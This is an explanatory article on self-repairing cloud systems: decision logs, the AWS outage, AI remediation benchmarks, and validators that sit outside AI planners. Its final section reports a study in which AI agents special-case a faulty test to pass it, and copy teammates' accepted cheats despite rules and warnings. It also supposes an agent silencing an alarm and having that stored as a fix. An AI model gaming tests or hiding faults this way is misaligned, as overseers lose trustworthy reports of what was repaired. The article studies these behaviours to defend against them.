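| Goal | Load of at most 70%, set by the owner in March |
| Change | Started servers 11 to 15 |
| Expected result | Load of 70% at 20:19 |
| Actual result | Load of 72% at 20:19 |
| How to undo it | Stop servers 11 to 15 |

The record should include the goal because a mistake in the goal can cause strange behaviour in a distant part of the system and so be hard to trace. Comparing expected and actual results shows whether the loop's knowledge is still accurate.

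In Goujon's design, the system writes a log entry before it acts and doesn't act if the entry can't be saved. A separate component seals the log, so the part that made the change can't alter it later. Goujon concedes that the record of an agent's reasoning is good evidence about honest errors but doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the component that writes it.

A busy system may write thousands of log entries in a night. Li and colleagues list explaining logs as one use of language models, but a model can produce a plausible account that is wrong. Each statement in a summary should therefore link to the entries it is based on.

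### A manual route that works when the automation doesn't

The Amazon engineers had to repair some of their tools before they could finish repairing the service. Emergency tools shouldn't depend on the system they are meant to fix, but this is hard to ensure in a large cloud because many services use the same database. AWS had designed the Enactor with few dependencies for this reason, but the Enactor was part of the fault.

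A backup can also fail because its designers planned for a component to stop responding but not for it to return wrong data. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass the subsystem that looked up account data if that subsystem didn't respond. But the subsystem responded with invalid data, so customers couldn't open support cases until 2:40 am.

Separate switches were a great help because engineers could stop the load balancers from removing capacity while the rest of the automation kept running. A single emergency stop would have been much less useful, since people can't do by hand what all of those loops do. Switching off a loop must also leave the system in a safe state. For example, if the website's owner turns off the scaling loop, the 15 servers should keep running.

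Finally, people need a procedure and some practice using it. Bainbridge's argument about plant operators applies more strongly here, because a self-managing system leaves people only the faults it couldn't repair.

### Generative AI in the loop

Li and colleagues found possible uses for generative AI in every part of the loop. It can turn free-text logs into structured data, forecast demand, propose repairs, learn from failed attempts, and build models of the system from its documents. They also list serious problems. Large models are slow and expensive to run, can produce different outputs from the same input, and sometimes produce false information. A programmer can catch false information while designing a system, but there may be nobody to catch it if the system acts on the model's output immediately.

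Memory seems to be one of the more practical additions to self-repairing systems. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), in which the "operator" is software, describes an AI agent that stores successful repairs as "playbooks" for later use. Across 11 applications, the agent fixed recurring faults up to 2.1 times faster than one without memory.

Running a live service for a long time is much harder than fixing one fault. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults into an online service over an hour, with around six active at once, and tested ten methods for handling them. For each fault, a method earned a third of a point for connecting the right alerts, a third for finding the cause and a third for repairing the fault. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in the main tests. A set of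 fixed rules with no AI came second with 33.5. The best method also used fixed rules to group the alerts and called a language model only for diagnosis and repair.

In one run, the coding agent Claude Code identified the broken service but then tried two useless changes and a patch that the system rejected. When the agent chose the right repair, only two minutes remained before the fault was due to disappear, too little time for the repair to take effect. Some of the other agents left users worse off than if nobody had done anything.

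These results reflect the difficulty of the job more than the limits of AI. Tian and colleagues tested only two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and spent less than $8 a run. Faults lasted four to twelve minutes, so Amazon's engineers, who needed 50 minutes to find theirs, would also have scored badly. In an earlier test with one fault at a time, agents fixed up to 78.5% of the faults.

### Separating the planner from the validator

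An AI planner can be wrong, so several recent designs place the decision to act outside it. In *AOI* (2026), one agent reads the system's data to diagnose a fault, and a gate controls the agent that can make changes. The framework in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) treats an AI's repair as untrusted code. It runs the repair in a copy of the system, estimates how much damage it could do, and allows it only if the chance of being able to undo it meets a threshold set by operators. *From Assistance to Agency* (2026) found that AI agents that help release software are also limited mostly by outside controls.

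*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) presents the most rigorous version. In its main example, a simulated robot has to visit three places in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move has a 70% chance of going in the intended direction and a 15% chance of slipping to each side. A language model writes a list of rules for the robot, such as preferring moves that bring it closer to the goal and can't slip into the obstacle's path.

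A separate program, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the worst-case probability that the rules meet each requirement on the map. Suppose the robot must reach the second place before the third with a probability of at least 80%. A list of rules that achieves 82.2% passes if it also meets the other requirements. If a list achieves only 79.3%, it fails, and the system looks for another in its library. If none there passes, the language model writes a new one, with feedback about where the failures happen. If no list passes, the robot normally doesn't start.

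On maps that the language model hadn't seen, about 90% of the tests ended with verified rules, compared with at most 77% for other methods. Checking an existing list was 15 to 103 times faster than computing a new strategy for the map. The guarantee depends on the map and the probabilities, not on how the language model arrived at its rules. If the real robot slips more often than those probabilities imply, the calculated 82.2% no longer applies.

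The result of the check must also still be valid when the system acts. Amazon's Enactor compared its plan with the previous one, but so early that the result was out of date by the time it applied the plan. Checking as part of each write would probably have stopped the old plan.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A validator that catches nearly every bad action may still not stop other agents from copying those actions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

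Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a rejected cheat in the record cheated anyway. The record showed them a method that passed the test, even though the method was marked as rejected.

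Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning from an honest teammate and 2 after two. Once a cheat had been accepted into the record, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. All the tasks were programming problems, so the percentages may not apply to repairing cloud services.

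The same mechanism could occur in a self-managing system, because its agents also share knowledge. Suppose an agent responds to a fault by turning off the alarm that reported it. If the system counts the absence of an alarm as success, it may store this response as a playbook, and other agents will find it whenever a similar alarm sounds. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. For the website, such a test could send real requests to the repaired service and check the returned pages before the repair enters the shared knowledge.
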